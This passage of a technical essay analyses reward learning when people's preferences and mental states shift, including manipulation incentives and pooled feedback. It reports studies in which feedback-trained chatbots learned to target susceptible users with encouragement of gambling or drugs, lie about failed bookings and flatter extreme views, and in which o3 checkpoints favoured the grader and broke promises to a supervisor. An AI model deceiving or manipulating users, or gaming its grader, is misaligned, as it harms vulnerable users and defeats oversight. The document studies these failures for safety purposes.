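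Derek's relief is brief because when the AI stops pushing him, he goes back to longing to be a poet, and the AI then plans to push him again. With the scores above and plans that look at least two steps ahead, he is a poet at every second step. Over ten steps he spends five as a poet, so his scores at the time add up to −50 instead of −90. Each plan to push him assumes that he will stay a poet, but the AI drops it one step later, so he never gets a literary career.

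Consulting the evaluator again also can't undo the permanent effects of an earlier plan. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent can begin producing diamonds in a way that nobody could easily halt afterwards. By the reward function it has at that point, each extra diamond is worth having. The agent can predict that the user will want no more after the first million, but it goes ahead anyway because its planning ignores the correction it expects.

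The two methods match only imperfectly, because Everitt and Hutter fit their reward model to all past feedback. They assume that the user has one intended reward function, so old answers remain useful evidence about it. If Derek said twenty times that he wanted to be a poet and has said once that he hates it, the model may well still assign a high reward to his being a poet. To follow his current state, it would have to give old answers less weight or record the state in which he gave each one.

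### What counts as an incentive

Everitt and Hutter conclude that their unaware agent has no incentive to tamper with feedback, and they count manipulating the user's preferences as tampering. Carroll and colleagues argue that the same method can still create incentives to influence the user. These conclusions can both be right because the two papers define incentives differently.

Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and mark the agent's decisions and the quantities it tries to maximise. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Under real-time reward, such a path runs through Bob's cognitive state, because his later states supply the later scores. Under initial reward, his later states supply no scores, so there is no such path, and any change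 the content still causes in him is a side effect.

Carroll and colleagues use a broad definition of influence incentives that includes side effects. In their example, an objective rewards only random behaviour, so the best policy acts at random. If those random actions happen to change the person, the objective creates an influence incentive.

The narrower definition helps predict what happens as systems become more capable. Everitt and Hutter want agents that won't manipulate people, no matter how capable the agents become. Under final reward, an assistant that got better at persuasion could use it to make Derek approve of anything. Under initial reward, the assistant gets no reward for his misery, so a more capable assistant has no reason to look for better ways of making him miserable.

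The definition is broader because Derek is miserable either way. Ignoring side effects is safe only if they tend to be mild, which requires stability. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Farquhar and colleagues suggesting that many real settings are not stable enough. One example in that work is a simulated recommender system. Stability is also hard to check in advance.

The man who drinks too little water complicates this division. The AI raises his target as a means of getting him to drink more, because his initial state scores how much he drinks. The AI's action therefore affects the reward through his state of mind, even though his new state never scores anything. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge a similar exception, since their argument fails when a changed reward function directly affects what happens next. This must be common with people, because what they want affects what they do.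 The robot that keeps its partner away from onions has the same kind of incentive. Taking feedback from one fixed state therefore removes the gain from changing the person's scores, but leaves any gain from changing the person's behaviour.

The broader definition has weaknesses too. It attributes an influence incentive even to a tutor whose pupil comes to enjoy mathematics, so finding an incentive doesn't show that anything is wrong. It also requires every optimal policy to influence the person, so there is no incentive if a policy that leaves the person alone ties for the best score. For example, if Derek's interaction lasts only one step, pushing him and leaving him alone both score 0 under initial reward. Training could still produce either policy, and one of them leaves him a poet.

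## Inferring a hidden cognitive state in new situations

In the examples so far, the AI knew whether Bob was natural or influenced and whether Derek was living as a poet. A deployed system has to infer these states from messages and clicks, often for people who are not in its training data. Carroll and colleagues argue that a policy can do this even if its developers never modelled cognitive states, as long as situations are expressive, dynamics are shared and training has good coverage.

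### What the three assumptions do

A situation is expressive if a deployed policy can infer the person's cognitive state θ from it. The policy only needs to infer the parts of θ that affect which action is best.

Bob's state is easy to infer from a log of the AI's actions, because it depends only on the last one. But if a friend turns him into a conspiracy theorist, the log won't contain that event, and the system will treat him as if he were still in his natural state. A recommender with years of someone's clicks will make this mistake less often than a chatbot reading a stranger's first message.

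Shared dynamics means that people in the same state change alike, so developers can use one person's history to predict another's. This assumption can easily fail without the developer noticing. Suppose everyone gives the same scores as Bob, but half of all natural users convert the first time they see conspiracy content and the other half never do. A developer who fits one conversion rate to everybody's first exposure gets 50%. At that rate, under real-time reward, trying to convert a natural user has a higher expected total than leaving them alone whenever at least four steps remain. Over ten steps, the system therefore shows the content to an immune user seven times and then stops, for a total of −670, compared with 100 for leaving that user alone.

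A policy that remembered its failed attempts could learn to stop after the first one. But it would then be distinguishing between two people who by definition have the same cognitive state, since they would score every possible step the same way. Developers can fix this by adding susceptibility to θ, along with anything else that affects how people change. As they add more, θ becomes harder to infer from a log and fewer people share any one value of it.

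That makes it harder for training to cover all the relevant states. Pooling data from many people helps, because a state that is rare for one person may occur often across the group, but it can't help with states that nobody has been in yet. Before companion chatbots existed, no dataset could include people who had spent a year confiding in one. A reward model will still produce a score for such a person, and optimizing a policy for that score may steer it toward the states where the score is too high.

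### When a wrong guess about the person matters

Suppose one step remains and the AI mistakes natural Bob for influenced Bob. If it maximizes real-time reward, it shows him the content, expecting a reward of 100, and gets −100. If it instead maximizes the fixed-state reward for natural Bob, it does nothing, because that reward uses natural Bob's scores whichever state the AI believes he is in.

A system trained on fixed-state reward needs information about the person's current state only to predict what will happen, not to score steps. Bob's state affects only his scores, so the system doesn't need it at all. With the man who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, however, an AI meant to get him to drink two units must use his current target to predict how much he will drink.

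### Updating a belief from cues

When the log doesn't reveal θ, a system can keep a belief b(θ), which assigns a probability to each state the person might be in. After the AI takes action a and observes something new, o, such as a message or a click, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

b_new(θ′) ∝ P(o | θ′) × Σ T(θ′ | θ, a) b(θ), summed over all θ

The sum predicts how the person's state may have changed since the last observation. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states in which o was likely. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

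Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to flattery and nobody's state changes during a conversation. A certain cue, such as asking the chatbot for permission, is 20 times as likely to appear in a message from a susceptible user as in one from another user. The odds that a user is susceptible start at 2 to 98. One cue multiplies the odds by 20, giving 40 to 98, or a probability of 29%. A second cue raises the probability to 89%, and a third raises it to over 99%. This is correct only if the cues are independent given whether the user is susceptible. If the second message just repeats the first, the probability should stay near 29%.

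Messages without the cue also matter, because they lower the probability that the user is susceptible. If the cue appears in 40% of susceptible users' messages and 2% of everyone else's, that probability is 20% after one message with the cue and one without.

How a system acts on such a belief depends on how users rate its replies. Suppose susceptible users rate an encouraging reply 9 and an honest warning 3, while other users give the opposite ratings. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating once the probability that a user is susceptible passes 50%, so the system gives honest warnings after one cue and encouragement after two. If the other users rated encouragement 7 instead, the threshold would fall to 25%, and the system would encourage everyone who gave one cue, although 71% of them aren't susceptible.

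The system's estimate of a user's state can also go out of date. Suppose that between conversations half of the susceptible users stop being susceptible and 1% of the others become susceptible, which keeps the overall share near 2%. If the system estimated an 89% chance that a user was susceptible, that estimate should fall to about 45% by the time the user returns. A system that treated susceptibility as permanent would keep using 89%.

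### Learning how people score and change

The calculation above took the probabilities as given. Somebody has to learn them, and Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure, their Algorithm 1, for learning a whole DR-MDP from data. It starts with a varied set of people whose current cognitive states are known and a set of recorded trajectories that also include those states. It then does the following:

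1. For each cognitive state θ, it gathers everyone currently in θ and runs a reward-learning method on them together, which gives R̂_θ.
2. It estimates from the trajectories how situations and cognitive states change after each action, which gives T̂.
3. It returns the set of learned reward functions and the estimated transition function.

For Bob's world, developers would ask natural people and influenced people separately about every possible step. This would recover both rows of Bob's score table, including the opinions that step-by-step ratings miss. But even if developers knew exactly how Bob thinks in each state, they would still have to decide which state's scores should count.

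Sorting people by cognitive state is difficult because developers must already know everything that affects how each person judges the AI, which is most of what they hoped to learn.

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 recommender simulation came closest to inferring hidden cognitive states in new situations. They assumed they knew how preferences produce choices but had to infer the preferences. At each step, a user with preferences u saw a selection of items and picked item x with probability proportional to x's share of the selection times e^(βu·x). Here u·x measures how well the item matches the user's preferences, and β measures how consistently the user picks good matches.

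A neural network took the selections and choices so far as input and produced a belief about the user's next preferences. The choice formula turned this belief into a prediction of the user's next choice. The researchers trained the network to assign higher probability to the actual choices, without giving it anyone's true preferences. They used 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each for training and another 2,500 for testing. The network estimated preferences about as well as exact Bayesian inference that used the true rules of preference change, and it still did well with a somewhat wrong choice formula.

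The network could also forecast how users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed. It predicted a user's preferences, simulated a choice from the new recommender's selection, added that choice to the user's history and repeated these steps. For a recommender that picked items at random, the forecast for a group of 1,000 users resembled how their preferences changed.

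The forecasts were less reliable for the recommender that had learned to shift people's preferences. Its estimated totals were 1.28 when judged by users' initial preferences and 2.05 when judged by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, but both true totals were negative. The estimates still ranked it below the version with a penalty for shifting preferences, but developers who used a fixed safety threshold instead of comparing the two systems could have approved it by mistake.

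### The same choices with opposite preferences

That simulation relied heavily on knowing the choice formula. Suppose a gambler picks an encouraging reply over a warning 73% of the time, and the probability of that choice is σ(β × gap), where the gap is how much more the gambler values encouragement. If β = 1 and the gap is 1, the gambler prefers encouragement and usually chooses it. If β = −1 and the gap is −1, the gambler would rather hear the warning but usually chooses against that preference, as people with addictions sometimes do. Both descriptions give 73%, so observing more choices between the same kinds of reply cannot show which one is right.

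Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to this problem in general. The usual assumption that people choose what they prefer more often than not excludes β = −1 without testing it. Developers could also ask the gambler on a calm morning, but they would then be trusting the calm gambler over the one in the casino.

A system that only has to predict the gambler's next thumbs-up can ignore this problem, because both descriptions lead to the same prediction. But if the system is meant to give the gambler what they prefer, the right reply depends on which description is true, and the two call for opposite replies. A model of someone's hidden state can therefore be very good at earning their approval without being any use for deciding what would help them.

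### Predicting the choices of new people

Most recent work on personalised reward models addresses the easier problem of predicting which response a new person will choose. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues introduced an influential method called Variational Preference Learning (VPL). An encoder network summarises several of a user's earlier choices as a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z. A decoder network then scores responses using a z drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises distributions that are far from a standard one.

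*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which adapted VPL for comparison with its own method, states the assumption that a user-specific reward function guides each user's preferences. Under this assumption, z describes who the person is and does not separately represent how they feel on a given day.

The encoder can also stop distinguishing between users. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL separated users on a toy dataset about pet preferences, but merged them into one cluster on more varied text with two or four types of user. They tested the encoder by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. In the failed cases, the encoder gave both users nearly the same z. The decoder had learned to predict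 choices from the prompt and responses alone, so the model had collapsed into one reward function shared by all users. They then trained the encoder to give opposite users opposite values of z, and they report less collapse and better predictions.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that training stopped in two simulated control tasks, one with a humanoid body and one in a kitchen, because the encoder began to output invalid numbers.

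How much does inferring the person help when it works? Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe each user as a mixture of shared preference styles and estimate the mixture from a few earlier choices. They measured how often each model predicted the choices of people outside its training data:

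| Model | Synthetic users (PersonalLLM, most diverse setting) | Real people (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 90.5% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 58.8% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.1% | 61.6% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With synthetic users, the new method removed almost half of the shared model's errors. With real people, who averaged fewer than six conversations each, it raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and VPL did worse than not personalising at all. So far, a handful of choices has revealed little about how a real person's preferences differ from everyone else's.

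These tests involve new people, but the generalisation argument also has to cover a familiar person in a new state. Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work, and their method would have difficulty with them because of how it combines evidence. Each earlier choice gives an estimate μ_i with variance σ_i², and the method averages these estimates with weights 1/σ_i², regardless of the order of the choices. The variance of the average is 1 / Σ(1/σ_i²), which falls with every added choice. Suppose ten choices put someone at +1 on a scale of taste, then the person changes and ten more put them at −1, all with equal weight. The combined estimate is 0, a taste the person never had, and the model is more confident in it than it was in the correct estimate after the first ten choices, because the variance has halved.

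### Singling out susceptible users

Policies can learn to infer people's states without an encoder or any instruction to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings in four environments:

| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | To encourage it |
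| Booking assistance | A user wants a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot sees | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, then decides and reports back | To play down the risks so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A user asks about a contested subject in a way that reveals their politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

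The therapy and political conversations each had one chatbot reply, and the other two kinds had up to two. A language model played the user and rated the latest reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged these ratings over each conversation, labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs. They then collected new conversations from the updated chatbot and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

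The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and rarely behaved badly except in some of the action-advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it behaved harmfully in all four environments. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most therapy users prefer honest advice and left a minority who wanted approval for their harmful plans. The chatbot saw notes on each user that described the minority as gullible or dependent and the majority as independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

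The word "gullible" is an obvious cue, so Williams and colleagues tried others with an even mix of the two groups. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and learned this faster than with the original notes. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to use the conversation itself to distinguish them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

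Those rates come from equal groups, where about 79% of the harmful conversations involved susceptible users. If the same rates held when only 2% of users were susceptible, the figure would be about 7%, and most of the people harmed would not be susceptible. But Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the mix, as the belief calculation also implies. When susceptible users are rare, encouraging someone of unknown type has a lower expected rating, so the chatbot should wait for stronger cues before doing so.

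#### Mitigations

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users already scored about the same as the original model on those tests, which contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

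The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter failed to catch this even though it had access to the error and had instructions to treat hiding it as deception.

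#### Whose evaluation did the chatbots learn?

Each rating came from the user's state just after the latest reply, so the closest objective is real-time reward over one or two steps, with each step scored by the state it produces. In action advice, this objective creates an incentive to change the user, because the simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which could raise their next rating.

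Therapy talk is different, and I think more instructive for the choice of evaluating state.

The chatbot gained by working out which kind of user it was talking to. It could not gain by changing users, because the simulation's instructions fixed what each one wanted and the conversation ended after one reply. Each user's state stayed the same throughout, so the ratings would have been identical under initial, real-time and final reward. To penalise the harmful replies, developers would have had to score every conversation from a different state, such as that of an independent user who wants honest advice. A chatbot trained on those scores could use the same cues to recognise a dependent gambler and give them more careful support.

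A system that can infer someone's state therefore does not necessarily serve them, and better inference makes a badly chosen objective more dangerous. The generalisation argument assumes that situations reveal the evaluator's state, but if they do, a system can also use that information to target people. Williams and colleagues point out that an anonymous annotator gives a chatbot nothing to target.

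The users were simulated, and the researchers set the susceptible users' preferences themselves, so the experiments can't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for endorsing their worst plans. But a chatbot can learn through training to target such users even when they are rare, and the targeting showed little sign of weakening as their share fell to 2%.

### Working out what the grader wants

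A policy can also learn to infer the preferences of the person or process that scores it, and these may differ from the user's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An automated process scored the model's outputs.

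When users and the grader want the same thing, a model that tries to please users behaves the same as one that tries to please the grader. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about those preferences. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured how far the two copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference. Reversing both preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too.

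Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of those three against each other, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

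Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

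In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The late version was the more honest one when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so a test of that condition alone would have favoured it.

These results come from models without the safety training that a released model would have, and an automated code grader has no changing cognitive state. The results are still relevant to the claim that a policy will generalise as if developers had modelled the evaluator's state explicitly. Even if a policy does generalise this way, it may do so by predicting what the evaluator would approve of, and take the user's wishes into account only where they affect the score. When users rate their own conversations, the user and the evaluator are the same person, but Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to encourage gamblers under those conditions.

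## When feedback from several states is pooled

When a reward model's input doesn't show whether natural or influenced Bob was answering, his labels contradict one another, and the model has to fit one set of scores to all of them.

Carroll and colleagues describe the result as fixed-state reward for a composite state, possibly one that nobody could be in. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make the same point about pooling feedback from many people, where the fitted scores belong to a "mythical" user. As with any other fixed state, a policy can't change the composite state's evaluations. But nobody chose this state, and Carroll and colleagues think an unplanned mixture is unlikely to balance a person's states correctly.

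### A vote between two Bobs

Suppose developers repeatedly ask Bob whether the AI should show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Natural Bob supplies 60% of the labels and influenced Bob 40%, and each always picks the option he scores higher. Doing nothing therefore wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a gap d between the two scores for which σ(d) = 0.6:

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

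A policy trained on these scores leaves Bob alone. Averaging the two Bobs' own scores, with the same weights, gives the opposite answer:

- Doing nothing: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34
- Showing content: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20

Showing content scores 14 higher on average because influenced Bob's preference is stronger, with his two scores 200 apart and natural Bob's 110 apart. Comparisons record which option each Bob picked but not how strongly he preferred it, so the fitted 0.41 only measures how unevenly the labels were split. The pooled model favours doing nothing once natural Bob supplies more than half of the labels, whereas the average favours it only once he supplies more than about 65%.

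More comparisons of the same kind would not show which option has the higher average score. If natural Bob scored the content at −200 instead of −100, he would make the same choices, but doing nothing would have the higher average score, by 46. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

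The average may not be the better answer. Averaging requires both Bobs to score in the same units. If influenced Bob's scores were half as large, doing nothing would win by 26. Averaging also gives more weight to whoever has the most extreme views, here the conspiracy theorist. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be dangerous, but they also describe a case where ignoring intensity does harm. In their example, most customers of a college-advice chatbot are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave the grants out, and the few students who badly need them never hear about them.

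Developers could try to collect the missing information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under a standard psychological model of choice, the time each person takes to choose can be used to recover a population's average preference. This method might work less well across one person's states, since a tired person may choose slowly even when their preference is strong.

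### The Borda count

With only two options, the pooled model follows the majority. The general rule for more options is less intuitive. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or what state they were in. Let p(a, b) be the probability that option a beats option b, averaged over the hidden contexts, and let p(a, a) be one half. The Borda count of a is its average win rate across the whole set of options A:

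BC(a) = (1 / |A|) × Σ p(a, b), summed over every b in A

The theorem is that the fitted score of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). BC stands for Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count. Fitting adjusts each option's score until no small change improves the fit. At that point, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate for an option with score t is the average of σ(t − r(b)) over all options b, which rises with t. Since the average is taken over the same options each time, an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

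The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each option any score, and comparisons between pairs picked uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues relax the last condition. If developers draw both options independently from some other distribution, the result still holds, but alternatives that are drawn more often count for more.

Now give the AI a second conspiracy video, which both Bobs consider worse than the first. Natural Bob still likes doing nothing best, and influenced Bob still likes it least. If the developers compare every pair equally often, the 60/40 labels give:

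| Option | Wins against doing nothing | Wins against the better video | Wins against the worse video | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Show the better video | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Show the worse video | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 | −1.24 |

The pooled model now favours showing Bob the better video, even though Bob's view of it hasn't changed in either state and doing nothing still beats each video in 60% of comparisons. The better video easily beats the worse one, and the Borda count includes those wins. If the developers had never compared the two videos with each other, both would have scored 0.41 below doing nothing. So the pooled reward depends on which pairs the developers show, as well as on who answers.

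This matters for language models because their candidate responses often include many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, though someone has to decide which responses count as close.

Other ways of processing the labels avoid the reversal in Bob's case. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. That produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Doing nothing wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds an approximation to this rule into the training loss. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, so it would also choose doing nothing.

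Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility these methods can lose. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for how reliably people choose what they prefer. When β is large, the best achievable average utility can be at least about β times what the pooled reward model delivers. For Nash learning, the worst-case ratio is about β/2, and no method can guarantee a better one if each user supplies a single comparison. These worst-case results again assume that different people's utilities are comparable.

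If every hidden context ranks one option above another, so does the Borda count of the pooled comparisons, a fact that *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses to learn safety rules that a crowd shares. Pooled comparisons would therefore favour inaction for the person who always prefers it but scores everything 20 points higher while influenced, whatever the mix of states, unlike real-time reward. But Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

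### One person as an electorate

The theorem's hidden contexts can vary within one person as well as between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention annotators whose preferences depend on the day of the week, in data that don't record the date. The mathematics is the same if each context is one of Bob's cognitive states.

Some changes of state do not distort the pooled ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it matches the average ranking if hidden context only adds noise to the scores, and this noise is independent for each option, has the same distribution for all of them, and meets a mild condition on its shape. Tiredness that makes Bob a bit careless about everything might come close to meeting these conditions, but becoming a conspiracy theorist does not, because it raises his score for the content by 200 and lowers his score for doing nothing by 110.

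The comparison with voting is weaker for deciding how much each state should count. Equal votes are easy to justify when the voters are different people, but it is much harder to see why a mood should count in proportion to how often someone in that mood leaves feedback. Suppose Bob is influenced only 20% of the time but is six times as likely to leave feedback when he is. Influenced Bob then supplies 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 labels for every 0.8 from natural Bob, or 60% of the total, so the pooled model favours conspiracy content.

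Voting theory also normally treats the voters as fixed, but an AI system can change Bob. Suppose a recommender shows him content at a random 40% of steps, and after each step he compares showing content with doing nothing. He is influenced 40% of the time, so the pooled model ranks doing nothing higher. The next recommender then shows him no content, and every later label comes from natural Bob. If the first recommender had shown content at 60% of steps, the pooled model would have ranked showing content higher, and every later label would have come from influenced Bob. In both cases, retraining turns a 60% majority of labels into 100%, although no single round of training rewarded the system for changing him.

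Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie. With the two videos, natural Bob could get the result he wants by pretending to prefer the worse video. The better video's count would fall to 0.43 and the worse one's would rise to 0.50, so doing nothing would win again with 0.57. Hardly any user would think of this, but an organised group of annotators might.

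### Predicting a spread of scores

Developers may not know that their labels come from several states. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) as a way to find out. Instead of one score, the model predicts a distribution of scores for each option, and a wide distribution suggests that something missing from the input affects people's judgments. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and uses

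P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other, categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

One measure of hidden context across a whole dataset is r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the options' means. A value near 1 means that the option being scored explains nearly all of that variation.

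The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 has a value equal to its number. An option at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average value rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda count drops from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, while DPL predicted wide distributions for the options that depended on the coin.

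The larger test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators compared chatbot responses by either helpfulness or harmlessness. Harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels, so a model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested each reward model on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

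| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, pooled labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-deviation DPL, pooled labels | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, pooled labels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
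| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL alone made the jailbreak problem slightly worse. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, which penalises a response that is good by one standard and terrible by the other. Pooling also lowered r². In the mean-and-deviation version, r² fell from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate datasets to 0.53 on the pooled data. In the categorical version, it fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. Since the mean-and-deviation version gave 0.53 on pooled data and the categorical version gave 0.53 on a single standard, r² is useful for comparing datasets with the same method, but a single value is a poor test of whether data were pooled.

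The 1st percentile wouldn't distinguish Bob's two actions, because his lowest score for each is −100. DPL would also have trouble learning his scores, because it treats the scores of two options as independent draws, while Bob judges both in the same state. If the model had the right distribution for each action, it would predict that Bob prefers doing nothing 48% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, so training would push it away from those distributions.

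Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a more general limit. Doubling every mean and deviation leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons aren't enough to determine how wide the distributions are in absolute terms. In their experiments, the plain mean-and-deviation model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. They fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 10, and a response clears them 84% and 50% of the time, its mean and deviation must both be 10. With labels from a small DeepSeek model, their method was more accurate than Bradley–Terry on one benchmark (80.4% against 71.7%) but slightly less accurate on another (58.2% against 59.3%).

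A single mean and deviation also describe Bob badly, because his scores for the content cluster at −100 and 100 with nothing in between. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks and finds them more often for responses on which human annotators disagree more.

Even a good measure of disagreement doesn't reveal its cause. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting differences between annotators from random noise, or from ties that the interface forced people to break. Asking the same annotator the same question twice can separate lasting differences from the other two causes. Their measure of lasting disagreement is twice the difference between the rate at which different annotators disagree and the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves.

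For Bob, each sitting can be treated as a separate annotator. Two labels from separate, randomly chosen sittings disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, but two from the same sitting always agree. If someone with no distinct states picked "do nothing" at random 60% of the time, his labels would disagree 48% of the time in both cases. The test works only if Bob's state doesn't change between the two questions. If the developers wait a month before asking again, natural Bob may give one answer and influenced Bob the other, and the disagreement will look like noise.

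## Separating real change from noise over time

If an annotator prefers one reply in January and the other in March, their evaluations may have changed, or they may have been nearly indifferent both times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who compares the same two replies twice, and whose scores for them differ by 1, will choose differently the second time 39% of the time, even if their scores never change.

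To distinguish a change from this kind of noise, developers need to ask people the same questions more than once and record when they answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available, but direct measures of the annotator's state usually aren't.

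### Choosing between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants had up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in random order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

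Response instability is how often a person departs from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who sees a comparison ten times and picks patient A eight times has an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for comparisons with more trade-offs. People who relied on more features or took longer to answer were also less stable. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. But a person with a fixed reward function would also reverse their answers more often on close calls, so the effect of difficulty doesn't show that anyone's evaluations changed.

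Model instability is meant to capture changes in how a person decides. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for chance:

Model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

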